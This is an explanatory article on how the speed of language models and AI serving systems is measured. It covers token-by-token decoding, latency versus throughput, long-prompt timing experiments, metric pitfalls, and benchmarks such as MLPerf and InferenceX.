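# Measuring How Fast AI Systems Work, and Whether Speed Is Part of Capability

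## What it means for an AI system to be fast

The operating speed of an AI system is the rate at which a trained system reads input, generates output and finishes the work it is given. Speed is separate from the quality of that work. Most available measurements cover language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

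"Speed" can refer to several different quantities. Because of how language models produce text, a chatbot can be slow for a user even when the company running it accurately reports record output per second.

### How a language model produces text

Language models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that one token of English is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Models divide text differently, so 100 tokens per second from one model may be slightly more or less text than the same rate from another.

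To produce a token, the model makes a forward pass, one run of its input through the whole network. The pass yields a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software then picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Jin (2026), in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, traces the wait between tokens to the formula that defines an ordinary ("autoregressive") language model:

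P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The left side is the probability of a whole sequence of n tokens. Each factor on the right is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The model cannot compute the probabilities for the fifth token until the software has picked the fourth, so writing n tokens takes n forward passes in a row. Better hardware can shorten each pass, but it cannot run two passes for the same response at the same time.

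The prompt is different because all of its tokens exist before the model starts. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the handling of a request into two phases. During prefill, the machine processes the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, until the model generates a special token that marks the end. A machine may process a 2,000-token prompt in one pass, but it needs about 2,000 passes to produce an answer of the same length.

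*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a naive method of decoding in which the model processes the entire text again for every new token. In practice, serving software avoids this repeated work by storing each token's intermediate results in a key-value cache and reusing them in later passes. Each pass still needs the newest token, so it must wait for the previous pass to finish.

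*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that a chip's arithmetic speed limits prefill, whereas memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch stored numbers, limits decode. A new chip with twice the arithmetic speed but the same memory bandwidth could therefore process long prompts much faster while generating answers at nearly the same speed as before.

Some methods avoid running a large model once for every token. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) pairs a large model with a small one that takes less compute. The small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. It can check them in parallel because the predictions supply the earlier tokens it would otherwise have to wait for. The software keeps the predictions up to the first one that fails the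 check, replaces that one and repeats the process from there. In one example, a 38-token sentence took nine passes of the large model, which still had to run one after another.

Diffusion language models differ even more from the ordinary design. They start with a row of blanks and fill in several at each pass, not necessarily from left to right. According to Jin, how many blanks a model can reliably fill at once is an open problem.

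### Latency, serial speed and throughput

People use "speed" for at least three quantities, and a system can do well on one of them and badly on another.

Latency is the wait for one result. For a chatbot's answer, it includes any time in a queue, then prefill, then decode. Serial speed is how fast one chain of steps advances when each step needs the result of the one before. In an ordinary language model, the tokens per second within a single response measure it directly. Throughput is the total work a system completes per second across all requests.

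Suppose a machine serves 1,000 users at once and each receives 50 tokens per second. After ten seconds, each user has 500 tokens. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) calculates decode throughput as the length of each output times the number of requests in the batch, divided by the decoding time. Here that is 500 × 1,000 ÷ 10, or 50,000 tokens per second.

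Each line of reasoning on that machine runs at no more than 50 tokens per second. If a user sets a problem that takes 30,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer arrives after ten minutes, during which the machine produces 30 million tokens, nearly all of them for other people. The user could ask for 1,000 attempts instead of one, and the best of them might well beat a single attempt, but each would still need ten minutes to generate 30,000 tokens.

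Operators accept this arrangement because decoding one request at a time wastes the hardware. For each pass, the chips must fetch the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory, and one fetch can serve every request in the batch. How To Scale Your Model works through the arithmetic for LLaMA 2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, assuming long texts and perfect efficiency:

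| Requests in the batch | Time per pass | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 ms | 201 | 201 |
| 16 | 20 ms | 788 | 49 |
| 240 | 249 ms | 964 | 4 |

The last column is the total divided by the number of requests. From the top row to the bottom, throughput rises almost fivefold while the serial speed that each user gets falls by a factor of 50. The bottom row is hypothetical, since these eight chips would run out of memory well before 240 requests, but throughput and speed per user usually move in opposite directions like this. Salaria, Liu and Gonzalez (2025), in *Meta-Metrics and Best Practices for System-Level Inference Performance Benchmarking*, note that tuning a system for throughput typically increases latency, and tuning it for latency typically reduces throughput. A conversation needs short waits, while a firm that wants a million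 documents summarized by Monday needs throughput and has little reason to care how long any one document takes.

A model with higher serial speed can also have higher latency, because models generate very different numbers of tokens to answer the same question. Many current models produce reasoning tokens, in which they work out the answer before giving it. OpenAI bills for these tokens but does not display them as answer text. A model that writes 50 tokens per second needs eight seconds of decoding to give a 400-token answer. A second model writes twice as fast, at 100 tokens per second, but reasons for 3,000 tokens before giving an answer of the same length, so it needs 34 seconds, more than four times as long.

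More machines can shorten a wait when the work divides into parts that do not depend on each other. Translating a thousand letters divides easily, but most reasoning divides only in places. In a small geometry problem from Jin, the model has to find the coordinates of some points, recall the distance formula, and put the coordinates into it. The first two steps could happen at the same time, but the third has to wait for both. An ordinary language model does all three in sequence anyway, so some of the delay comes from writing sequentially and some from the problem itself.

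### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

A similar division exists in philosophy. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways an intellect could far surpass the human one.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's simplest example, a whole brain emulation (a working copy of a human brain in software) running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

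A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Adding more intellects or organizing them better improves it, and it is well suited to tasks that can be divided into parts.

A quality superintelligence thinks better, so it can carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. *Quality superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry by Pablo and Leo based on the book, also requires such a system to be at least as fast as a typical human mind. Speed is therefore part of the definition even for the form that is supposed to be about quality, which is one reason people disagree over whether speed should have its own score.

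*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares these improvements to those of a baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better cakes. The guide also explains why more minds are a poor substitute for a faster one. A group needs a task it can split, loses time to communication, and cannot produce a single unit of work as quickly as a comparable fast individual. If the task is to find one fact on the internet, a person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one.

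This suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can. One objection in the guide is that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches. But according to the guide, this is probably not a real advantage of numbers, since a single fast system could try different approaches in turn. The three forms differ in what they can do directly, but Bostrom thought that each could eventually produce the others.

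Serial speed is the engineering quantity closest to Bostrom's speed superintelligence. Throughput is closer to his collective superintelligence, but the match is loose because a machine holding a thousand separate conversations has high throughput even though nothing joins them into a larger mind. No measure of speed corresponds to his quality superintelligence.

### Operating speed and the pace of AI progress

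News reports that AI is "speeding up" usually use speed in another sense, to mean that better systems are appearing at shorter intervals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR is an independent evaluator and had unusual access to Anthropic's internal information, but outsiders cannot check most of the basis for the estimate because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

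The pace of AI progress is how quickly successive models improve over months and years. Operating speed is how quickly one trained model works on given hardware, measured in seconds or hours. A doubling of the pace of progress therefore does not mean that any model answers twice as fast, and a figure for one is no evidence about the other. Progress can even come with slower operation, as when a new model solves harder problems than its predecessor by reasoning for longer. The two do affect each other, since researchers who get results from their AI tools sooner may build the next model sooner.

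### What a speed figure leaves open

What "fast" means depends on what the tester timed. It may be the wait for the first token, the rate of the tokens after it, the whole response, or a whole task, including tool use and pauses. Which of these matters depends on the use. Agrawal and colleagues report that, in records of real requests to Microsoft's Azure service in 2024, the median coding request had a prompt of 1,928 tokens and an output of only eight. A high output speed helps very little with a request like that because the output is so short. The median conversation had a shorter prompt, 928 tokens, and a longer output, 41 tokens.

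The meaning of a speedup also depends on what the tester held fixed. The speculative decoding of Leviathan and colleagues made an 11-billion-parameter model run two to three times faster with no change in output quality, because their rule for accepting and rejecting guesses leaves the probability of every possible output unchanged. Jin trained models to mark the parts of an answer that do not depend on each other, so that the software could generate those parts at the same time. These models ran 1.21 to 1.93 times faster, and their scores on AlpacaEval, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers, ranged from 2.2% higher to 7.1% lower. A reader cannot tell from the speedup alone whether the answers stayed as good.

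Like quality, the number of users sharing a machine can change unnoticed. In the LLaMA example, the same model on the same chips writes 201 tokens per second for a user who has the machine alone and 49 for a user who shares it with 15 others. An advertisement could give either number as the model's speed.

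## Timing a single response from a language model

To time one response, a tester runs a script that sends a prompt to the model and records when each piece of the reply arrives. Two careful testers can get different speeds for the same model on the same day because the result depends on the prompt, how busy the service is, and what each tester counts as a token.

### The procedure and the metrics

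Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Methodology for Large Language Model Serving*, describes how to run such a test. Gaikwad submitted the document to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, but it is one researcher's draft and has no official standing. Most of these steps follow it:

1. Fix the prompt and the output length. The tester can cap the number of output tokens or tell the model exactly what to write. The type of text matters too, because speculative decoding saves more time when the small model guesses well.
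2. Warm up the system. A server that has just started is slower than usual, so Gaikwad requires at least 100 requests or 10,000 output tokens, whichever is greater, before measurement begins.
3. Start the clock immediately before sending the request.
4. Log the arrival time of every token, to the millisecond or better.
5. Repeat the test at different hours, since the number of other users changes through the day.
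6. Report the median and the slow tail. The usual figure for the tail is the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish. Gaikwad asks for at least 1,000 requests to estimate it, and 10,000 for the slowest one in a thousand.

The tester also has to state which steps the timing includes. A test of the model's serving software alone leaves out the login checks, safety filters and internet connection that a customer's request passes through, so it gives shorter times than a test of the public service.

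The log from step 4 is enough to calculate all the standard metrics. Suppose a reply's five tokens arrive 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 1.24 and 1.26 seconds after the script sends the request.

- **Time to first token** is 0.80 seconds. It includes the trip across the network, any time in a queue, and prefill.
- **Inter-token latency** is the gap between one token and the next. The four gaps here are 20, 20, 400 and 20 milliseconds.
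- **Time per output token** is the average of those gaps, 0.46 ÷ 4, or 115 milliseconds. Its inverse is the output speed, 8.7 tokens per second.
- **Normalised latency** is the total time divided by the number of output tokens, 1.26 ÷ 5, or 252 milliseconds per token.

For a reply of n tokens, the first two averages combine into a formula:

total time = time to first token + (n − 1) × time per output token

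The multiplier is n − 1 because it counts the gaps between tokens. The five tokens in the example have four gaps, so the total is 0.80 + 4 × 0.115 = 1.26 seconds.

By this formula, the part of a system most worth improving depends on the length of the response. With a first wait of 0.8 seconds and 20 milliseconds for each token after that, a 400-token answer takes 8.8 seconds. Halving the time per output token saves about four seconds, while halving the first wait saves only 0.4. An eight-token code completion takes 0.94 seconds, nearly all of it the first wait, so halving the first wait saves more.

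### An experiment with long prompts

Time to first token grows with the length of the prompt. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI measured how fast it grows for four commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. OpenAI doubles its input price for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. The group wanted to know whether waiting times differed in a similar way.

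Each prompt began with about 2,050 tokens of fixed text, followed by a 16-digit number that changed with every request. A long passage from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, came next, and then an instruction to reply with the single word "OK". Prompts ran from about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. Because the models wrote almost nothing and had their reasoning switched off, the time to first token was mostly prefill.

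AI services often store the results of prefill and reuse them when a new prompt starts with the same text. Each token's stored results depend on all the tokens before it, so changing the number forced the service to process everything after it again, while the fixed opening came from the cache every time. Epoch AI added the opening after early runs on Claude without any caching gave very scattered times. With it, the typical deviation from the median for Sonnet 5 at 250,000 tokens fell from 0.35 to 0.11 seconds. Epoch AI guesses that requests with a shared opening tend to go to the same machines.

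The script sent one request at a time, in blocks that each contained one prompt of every length in shuffled order. If the script had sent all the short prompts first and the long ones later, a rise in traffic during the test would have looked like an effect of length. The script sent 30 requests to Sol, 48 to Opus, 72 to Terra and 112 to Sonnet, which is enough to draw a curve but far too few to estimate a 99th percentile.

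Epoch AI then fitted this equation to each model's times:

wait = α + βx + γx²

Here x is the prompt length in millions of tokens, and the wait is in seconds. α is the delay that does not depend on length, β sets how much time each extra token adds, and γ sets how much the growth curves. If γ is zero, the wait grows linearly with prompt length.

A few very slow requests could bend such a curve by themselves. The main fit therefore used Student's t distribution for the noise, which allows for occasional extreme values and gives them less influence. Two other fits modeled part of the noise as delay that can only lengthen a wait, such as time in a queue. The methods gave very similar curvature for the GPT models, and little or none for the Claude models.

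For Terra, the fitted equation is 0.651 + 5.543x + 8.027x². For Sonnet 5, a straight line fits as well as a curve: 0.489 + 12.938x. Putting in two prompt lengths gives:

| Prompt length | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 0.65 + 0.55 + 0.08 = 1.3 s | 0.49 + 1.29 = 1.8 s |
| 850,000 tokens | 0.65 + 4.71 + 5.80 = 11.2 s | 0.49 + 11.00 = 11.5 s |

The squared term adds less than a tenth of a second to Terra's wait at 100,000 tokens, but it accounts for more than half of the wait at 850,000. Terra is still slightly faster than Sonnet at that length, and the two fits do not cross until about 900,000 tokens. Adding 10,000 tokens to a prompt lengthens Terra's wait by 0.07 seconds at 100,000 tokens and by 0.22 seconds at a million, while Sonnet's grows by 0.13 seconds at either length.

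The evidence is strong for three of the four models. The 95% interval for γ runs from 6.8 to 9.1 for Terra and from 9.0 to 13.0 for Sol, which rules out a straight line for both. For Sonnet it runs from −1.2 to 1.3. The Opus measurements were so noisy that their interval, from −6.3 to 9.7, includes both a straight line and a curve as steep as Terra's. The finding that Claude models scale almost linearly therefore rests mainly on the Sonnet measurements.

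A likely cause of the curvature is attention, the operation in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Full attention covers all earlier tokens, so doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples that part of the work. Some newer models use full attention in only some of their layers, such as one in four in the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5. Epoch AI infers that Anthropic has also found a way to reduce this work, although waiting times alone cannot identify the method.

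The group later ran the test on newer OpenAI models. With a 50,000-token prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol took 2.3 seconds to start its reply, while its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, took 1.3 seconds. With an 850,000-token prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol was faster, at 15.1 seconds compared with 17.4. Testing only short or only long prompts would therefore have given a misleading picture of whether the newer model was faster.

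### Delays from caches, queues and networks

Without a precaution like the changing number, caching can make a model look much faster than it is. When a tester sends the same prompt ten times, the service may do the full prefill only once. The tester then records one slow start and nine fast ones, and the median is shorter than the wait anyone with a new prompt would get. OpenAI and Anthropic report how many input tokens came from the cache, so Epoch AI could check that count on every request. Switching caching off is not always right, because each turn in a long conversation repeats the earlier ones and users benefit from the stored results.

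Queueing has the opposite effect. A request that arrives at a busy moment waits for a machine, so its first token is late even if the rest of the reply comes at the normal rate. Because a queue can only add time, most measurements fall near a minimum, with a long tail of slow ones. A few slow requests can change the mean a lot. The median changes much less, but it leaves out the slow requests that users complain about, which is why step 6 includes both.

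Distance from the server delays every token by about the same amount, because all the tokens travel the same route. The whole reply arrives later, but the gaps between tokens stay about the same. An extra 100 milliseconds is a large error when the wait is 200 milliseconds but negligible when it is 11 seconds. In the long-prompt experiment, a constant delay would raise α without affecting γ. Gaikwad recommends measuring the network's round-trip time separately, and allows testers to subtract an estimate of it if they disclose the adjustment.

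### Errors in counting tokens

A model can look faster than an equally fast one if its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, produces more tokens from the same text. Suppose two models each write the same 300-word answer in eight seconds, but one tokeniser cuts it into 400 tokens and the other into 500. The first model's measured speed is 50 tokens per second and the second's is 62.5. A tester can detect this error by counting words or characters instead and checking whether the ranking changes. Gaikwad allows testers to use either each model's own tokeniser or one reference tokeniser for all of them, and recommends the reference tokeniser for comparing systems.

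This also affects the comparison of Terra with Sonnet. The prompts had identical token counts within each company's pair of models, but 850,000 OpenAI tokens may not be the same amount of text as 850,000 Anthropic tokens. The small gap between 11.2 and 11.5 seconds is therefore weak evidence about which model processes a given book faster. The difference in the shape of their timing graphs is more reliable, because changing the unit of length cannot turn a straight line into a curve.

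Services also tend to send tokens in chunks. If a model produces a token every 20 milliseconds and the service sends them in groups of five, the log contains four gaps of zero and then one of 100 milliseconds. The average gap is still correct, but the median is zero. The error is worse if a script counts each chunk as one token, because it then reports 10 tokens per second instead of 50. Gaikwad recommends using the server's own timestamps for each token if they are available. Otherwise, a tester can report the time between chunks and label it as such.

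Hidden reasoning can cause the largest errors. At 100 tokens per second, the 3,000 reasoning tokens in the earlier example take 30 seconds, during which no text appears, and the 400-token answer takes another four. Dividing the 400 visible tokens by the full 34 seconds gives about 12 tokens per second. Dividing all 3,400 billed tokens by the four seconds of visible text gives 850. An implausibly high speed after a long wait is a sign of the second mistake.

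### Averages that conceal bad waits

In the five-token example, the time per output token was 115 milliseconds, the average of three gaps of 20 milliseconds and one stall of 400. A second system with four equal gaps of 115 milliseconds would get the same score but feel quite different to use, so telling the two apart requires measuring the individual gaps.

Agrawal and colleagues measured a realistic case of this by running Llama-3 70B, an open model, with speculative decoding on four Nvidia H100 chips. About 75% of the gaps between tokens were close to zero because the large model had accepted several of the small model's guesses at once, so the median gap would have made output look almost instant. The median time per output token was 1.3 times lower than with ordinary decoding, but at the 99th percentile it was 1.16 times higher. The first token also came later, since the small model had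 to process the prompt too. Speculative decoding can therefore look faster or slower than ordinary decoding, depending on which of these figures the tester reports.

Normalised latency can hide a long queue. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two requests each wait ten seconds for a machine and then receive a token every 20 milliseconds. One asks for ten tokens and the other for 1,000. Their normalised latencies are 1.02 and 0.03 seconds per token, which makes the second look 34 times better, although both users waited ten seconds before any output appeared. In a real test on summarising scientific papers, the serving program vLLM kept 60% of requests waiting for more than 25 seconds before it started on them, but a chart of normalised latency barely showed the delay.

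Dividing the delay by the length of the prompt can mislead in the same way. A delay of 100 milliseconds per input token sounds short, but for a 100,000-token prompt it adds up to nearly three hours. Agrawal and colleagues found that the published results for LoongServe, a system for long prompts, implied waits of thousands to tens of thousands of seconds before the first token, so long that a speedup would be of little use to someone waiting for a reply.

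These practices are common in the research literature. Of the 12 serving systems the team reviewed, only five had results showing the full distribution of times or at least several percentiles, only three avoided averages that could obscure what users experience, and only three were tested on sufficiently varied requests. Variety matters because tuning a system for one type of request can halve its performance on another, according to earlier work the team cites.

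Other flaws concern the system chosen for comparison. Researchers may tune their own system carefully and run its rival on default settings, or test a memory-saving method only on older models that use a lot of memory. They may also credit a new idea with gains that came from better programming. NanoFlow's developers reported 1.91 times the throughput of earlier systems. When they tested the parts separately, their main idea accounted for a gain of only 16%. Agrawal and colleagues praise them for publishing such a breakdown, which few others do.

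### The speeds of commercial models in November 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* explains how an independent benchmarking company runs such tests for buyers of AI services, most of whom do not run their own. Every six hours, its scripts send the same newly drawn prompts to every service. Some requests have about 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 input tokens, and others are tasks in which the model uses tools over several turns. For each type of request, the company takes the median of each run and averages those medians over five days. If a request fails through the provider's fault, the company counts its speed as zero.

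The scripts all run in one Google data centre region in the United States, so a provider with servers nearby may have shorter waiting times. The company now counts tokens as each provider reports them. Until November 2026 it used a single OpenAI tokeniser for every model, which made tokens per second easier to compare.

A provider could also cheat by recognising the test requests and running them on machines with little other traffic, where they would finish sooner. Artificial Analysis forbids this and checks for it by comparing results from its main account with results from accounts that providers cannot link to the company.

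On 3 November 2026, Artificial Analysis changed its definition of output speed. Under the old definition, given in its *LLM Performance Leaderboard*, timing started when the first chunk arrived. The new definition divides all output tokens, including reasoning tokens, by the total time since the request. For a 500-token reply that starts after two seconds and then runs at 100 tokens per second, the old definition gives 100 tokens per second and the new one gives about 72.

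The table combines both methods. The figures for 4 November, from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, follow the old definitions. The figures for 23 November give the time to the first token of the actual answer. They come from a later version of the *LLM Leaderboard* and, for one model, from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. The word in brackets is the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons.

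| Model | Output speed, 4 Nov. (tokens per second) | Time to first token, 4 Nov. | Time for a 500-token answer, 4 Nov. | Time to first answer token, 23 Nov. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | not listed | not listed | not listed | 198 s |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 89 | 152 s | 158 s | 69 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 94 | 627 s | 633 s | 337 s |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 67 | 348 s | 356 s | 200 s |
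| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 139 | 452 s | 456 s | 240 s |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 30 | 3 s | 86 s | 145 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max) | 165 | 1 s | 16 s | 41 s |

By 23 November OpenAI had replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. Most waits fell between the two dates, but the prompts and definitions both changed, so the drop doesn't show that the models became faster. Some other available models are faster than these. On 4 November Celeris-1 wrote 1,581 tokens per second and Mercury 2.5 wrote 1,178, though the leaderboard gave no intelligence score for either.

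The results for Kimi K3.1 Pro show why the company now times the first answer token. On 4 November, Kimi's first token arrived after three seconds and Gemini 4 Carbon's after 152. But Kimi's service sends its reasoning to the user, so its first token was part of the reasoning, while Gemini's was part of the answer. Kimi's full response took 86 seconds. Writing a 500-token answer at 30 tokens per second takes about 17 seconds, so Kimi spent about 66 seconds reasoning after the first token arrived. Kimi was 47 times faster than Gemini by time to first token, but less than twice as fast by time to a complete answer.

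For most of these models, the number of reasoning tokens affects the wait far more than the output speed does. Under the new method, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra ran at 45 to 49 tokens per second at all five of its effort settings. The first token of the answer arrived after three seconds at the lowest setting and after 200 seconds at the highest.

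## Measuring a system that serves many users at once

A shared machine generates text more slowly for each user as more people use it, so a speed figure means little unless the tester also reports the load.

### How batching affects each user

Serving software handles many requests together in a repeating cycle:

1. The software takes waiting requests, processes their prompts and adds them to the batch.
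2. The machine runs one forward pass for the whole batch, which produces one new token for every request in it.
3. Finished requests leave the batch, new ones take their places, and the next pass begins.

Everyone in the batch waits for the same pass, which takes longer when the batch is larger, though not in proportion, as in the LLaMA example. Leaving aside speculative decoding, which can produce several tokens per pass, two formulas follow:

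speed for each user = 1 ÷ time per pass

total output = number of requests ÷ time per pass

Take an imaginary machine that needs 20 milliseconds for a pass with 64 requests and 6.7 milliseconds for a pass with eight:

| | 64 users | 8 users |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second for each user | 50 | 150 |
| Total tokens per second | 3,200 | 1,200 |
| Time to write a 400-token answer | 8 s | 2.7 s |
| Answers completed per second | 8 | 3 |

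A company selling this machine would quote 3,200 tokens per second, because that figure determines how much work a buyer gets for the money. Someone using a chatbot that runs on it would quote 50, the speed of their own reply. A company selling a premium fast service might admit only eight users and advertise 150 tokens per second for each, at 2.7 times the hardware cost per token. All three figures are correct, but an advertisement for "3,200 tokens per second, and up to 150 per user" would be misleading, because no setting of the machine delivers both.

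The trade-off on real machines can be much steeper. *InferenceX Articles*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describe a system on which raising each user's speed tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut each chip's total output to one thirtieth, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

Beyond a certain load, adding users can reduce the system's total output as well as each user's speed. NVIDIA's *AIPerf*, the manual for a load-testing program, includes a test in which output per chip peaked at about 18,000 tokens per second with 200 simultaneous requests and fell to 15,000 with more than 500. Each user's speed fell from 365 tokens per second under light load to 129 under the heaviest, when requests were queueing.

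### Service-level targets, capacity and goodput

An operator can limit these delays by setting service-level targets, the longest waits it will accept. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives the example of a first token within 500 milliseconds and then no more than 50 milliseconds per token, or at least 20 tokens per second. That is plenty for a person reading along, since Agrawal and colleagues put typical reading speed at about six tokens per second. A coding agent whose output nobody reads as it appears could still benefit from more speed.

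Two measures build on such targets. Capacity is the highest rate of incoming requests that a system can sustain while meeting them. A tester also has to state how many requests must meet the targets, such as 99%. Goodput is the rate at which the system completes requests within every target:

goodput = requests completed within all targets ÷ length of the test in seconds

If the target for the imaginary machine is 100 tokens per second for each user, the 64-user setting has a throughput of 3,200 tokens per second but a goodput of zero, because every answer misses the target. The eight-user setting produces less than half as many tokens per second, but its goodput is three requests per second.

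Queues can have the same effect under a looser target. Suppose the target is 40 tokens per second with a first token within one second, and each answer is 400 tokens long. With 64 users, the machine completes eight answers per second. If nine requests arrive every second, the queue grows by one request per second. After eight seconds, a new request waits behind eight others for one second, and after a minute the wait is 7.5 seconds. From the eighth second on, every new request misses the target, so goodput soon falls to zero even though the machine still writes 3,200 tokens per second. With seven evenly spaced requests per second, throughput would drop to 2,800 tokens per second, but every request could meet the target. Real requests come in bursts, so an operator needs more spare capacity than in this example.

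According to Agrawal and colleagues, later research found that the throughput gains reported in some influential papers often did not appear in practice, because they depended on loads at which the slowest requests took unacceptably long.

Nexithon Technologies also describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius. They ran 512 coding-agent sessions at once on an eight-chip machine, for eight hours per configuration. In the basic configuration, the machine redid 60% of its prefill work because it had no room to keep the earlier results. Adding shared storage for those results raised output per chip by a factor of 3.7 and raised the share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds from 44% to 97%. If answers were about equally long in both configurations, the number of requests meeting that target rose about eightfold (3.7 × 97 ÷ 44), more than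 twice the gain in throughput. WEKA sells storage for this purpose, so it had an interest in the result.

The choice of latency targets can also change which system performs better. Some operators run prefill and decode on the same chips, and others use separate chips. Nexithon Technologies cites research on a serving system called TaiChi, which found that sharing chips works better when the time limit for the first token is tight and the limit for later tokens is loose, and that using separate chips works better in the opposite case.

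### MLPerf Inference

MLPerf Inference is a set of standard tests from MLCommons, an industry group with more than 125 member organizations. Each test specifies a model, a dataset and an accuracy target (Digital Matters, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, 2026), and entrants report how fast their hardware runs the model. MLCommons publishes the results in rounds, most recently v6.0 in April 2026 and v6.1 in September.

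The tests for large language models use up to three scenarios. The offline scenario has no latency limit, so it measures pure throughput. Soterra Labs' *MLPerf Inference Results* says the server scenario imitates live traffic, with requests arriving over time and a latency limit on each. The server result is therefore the system's capacity under that limit, in tokens per second. The interactive scenario has tighter latency limits.

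The benchmark also has two divisions. Entrants in the closed division must use the same model as MLCommons' reference version, which makes their results comparable. Entrants in the open division may retrain the model or choose another, so a high score there may come from using a model that is easier to run.

The v6.0 results show how much a latency limit can reduce throughput. StorageReview reports that NVIDIA ran the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 288 of its GB300 chips and reached 2,494,310 tokens per second offline and 1,555,110 in the server scenario, or about 8,700 and 5,400 per chip, a drop of 38%. A results table from NVIDIA lists 250,634 for the interactive scenario, but the table combines seven entries, and this figure may come from a smaller system. For another model, GPT-OSS-120B, the table shows a higher result for server than for offline. Removing a time limit can't make a machine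 slower, so those two figures probably come from different systems or differently tuned software.

HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X chips had the highest DeepSeek-R1 results in both the offline and server scenarios of v6.1. NVIDIA's largest GB300 system had 288 chips, so AMD's lead in total output does not mean its chips are faster. The article also reports that better software made NVIDIA's systems up to 1.6 times faster than in v6.0, so a result can be out of date within six months even if the hardware is the same.

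The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* found that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel each publicized MLPerf v6.0 results for the models, scenarios and system sizes that suited them best. Digital Matters adds that entrants tune their software for the test, so a buyer using standard settings will probably get lower performance. It also notes that the results don't include prices.

### From single results to curves

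An MLPerf Inference result describes one level of load. Since October 2025, SemiAnalysis has published a benchmark that covers a range of loads. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) introduced the benchmark under that name, and the firm renamed it InferenceX in early 2026. SemiAnalysis runs the tests itself and repeats them as software changes. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) says the firm mostly uses publicly recommended settings so that the results are close to what customers get.

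SemiAnalysis runs a model on one type of chip with a few simultaneous users, then with more, and tries different ways of dividing the work among the chips. Each run becomes a point on a chart, with tokens per second for each user on the horizontal axis and tokens per second for each chip on the vertical axis. SemiAnalysis then removes every point that another point beats on both axes. The remaining points form a curve called a Pareto frontier, along which one measure can improve only if the other gets worse. SemiAnalysis' *Pareto frontier* notes that no point on the curve is best for everyone. A buyer who needs 100 tokens per second for each user finds 100 on the horizontal axis and compares the heights of the different chips' curves there.

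SemiAnalysis first tested systems with prompts and answers of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. In August 2026 it added AgentX, a test that imitates coding agents. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, the firm recorded 393 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replaced the private text with artificial tokens while keeping the lengths, pauses and repeated passages. The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. Each configuration runs for an hour after a warm-up.

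The 2026 results include some close contests and some large differences:

- In August, TileRT, a program that speeds up decoding, reached 340 tokens per second for a single user on eight NVIDIA B200 chips. The previous best for the same model and text lengths was 181. TileRT could serve only one user at a time on those chips.
- In November, Amazon's Trainium3 chip led NVIDIA's GB300 by 4% on AgentX and delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar, but the GB300 system produced its first token sooner, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026).

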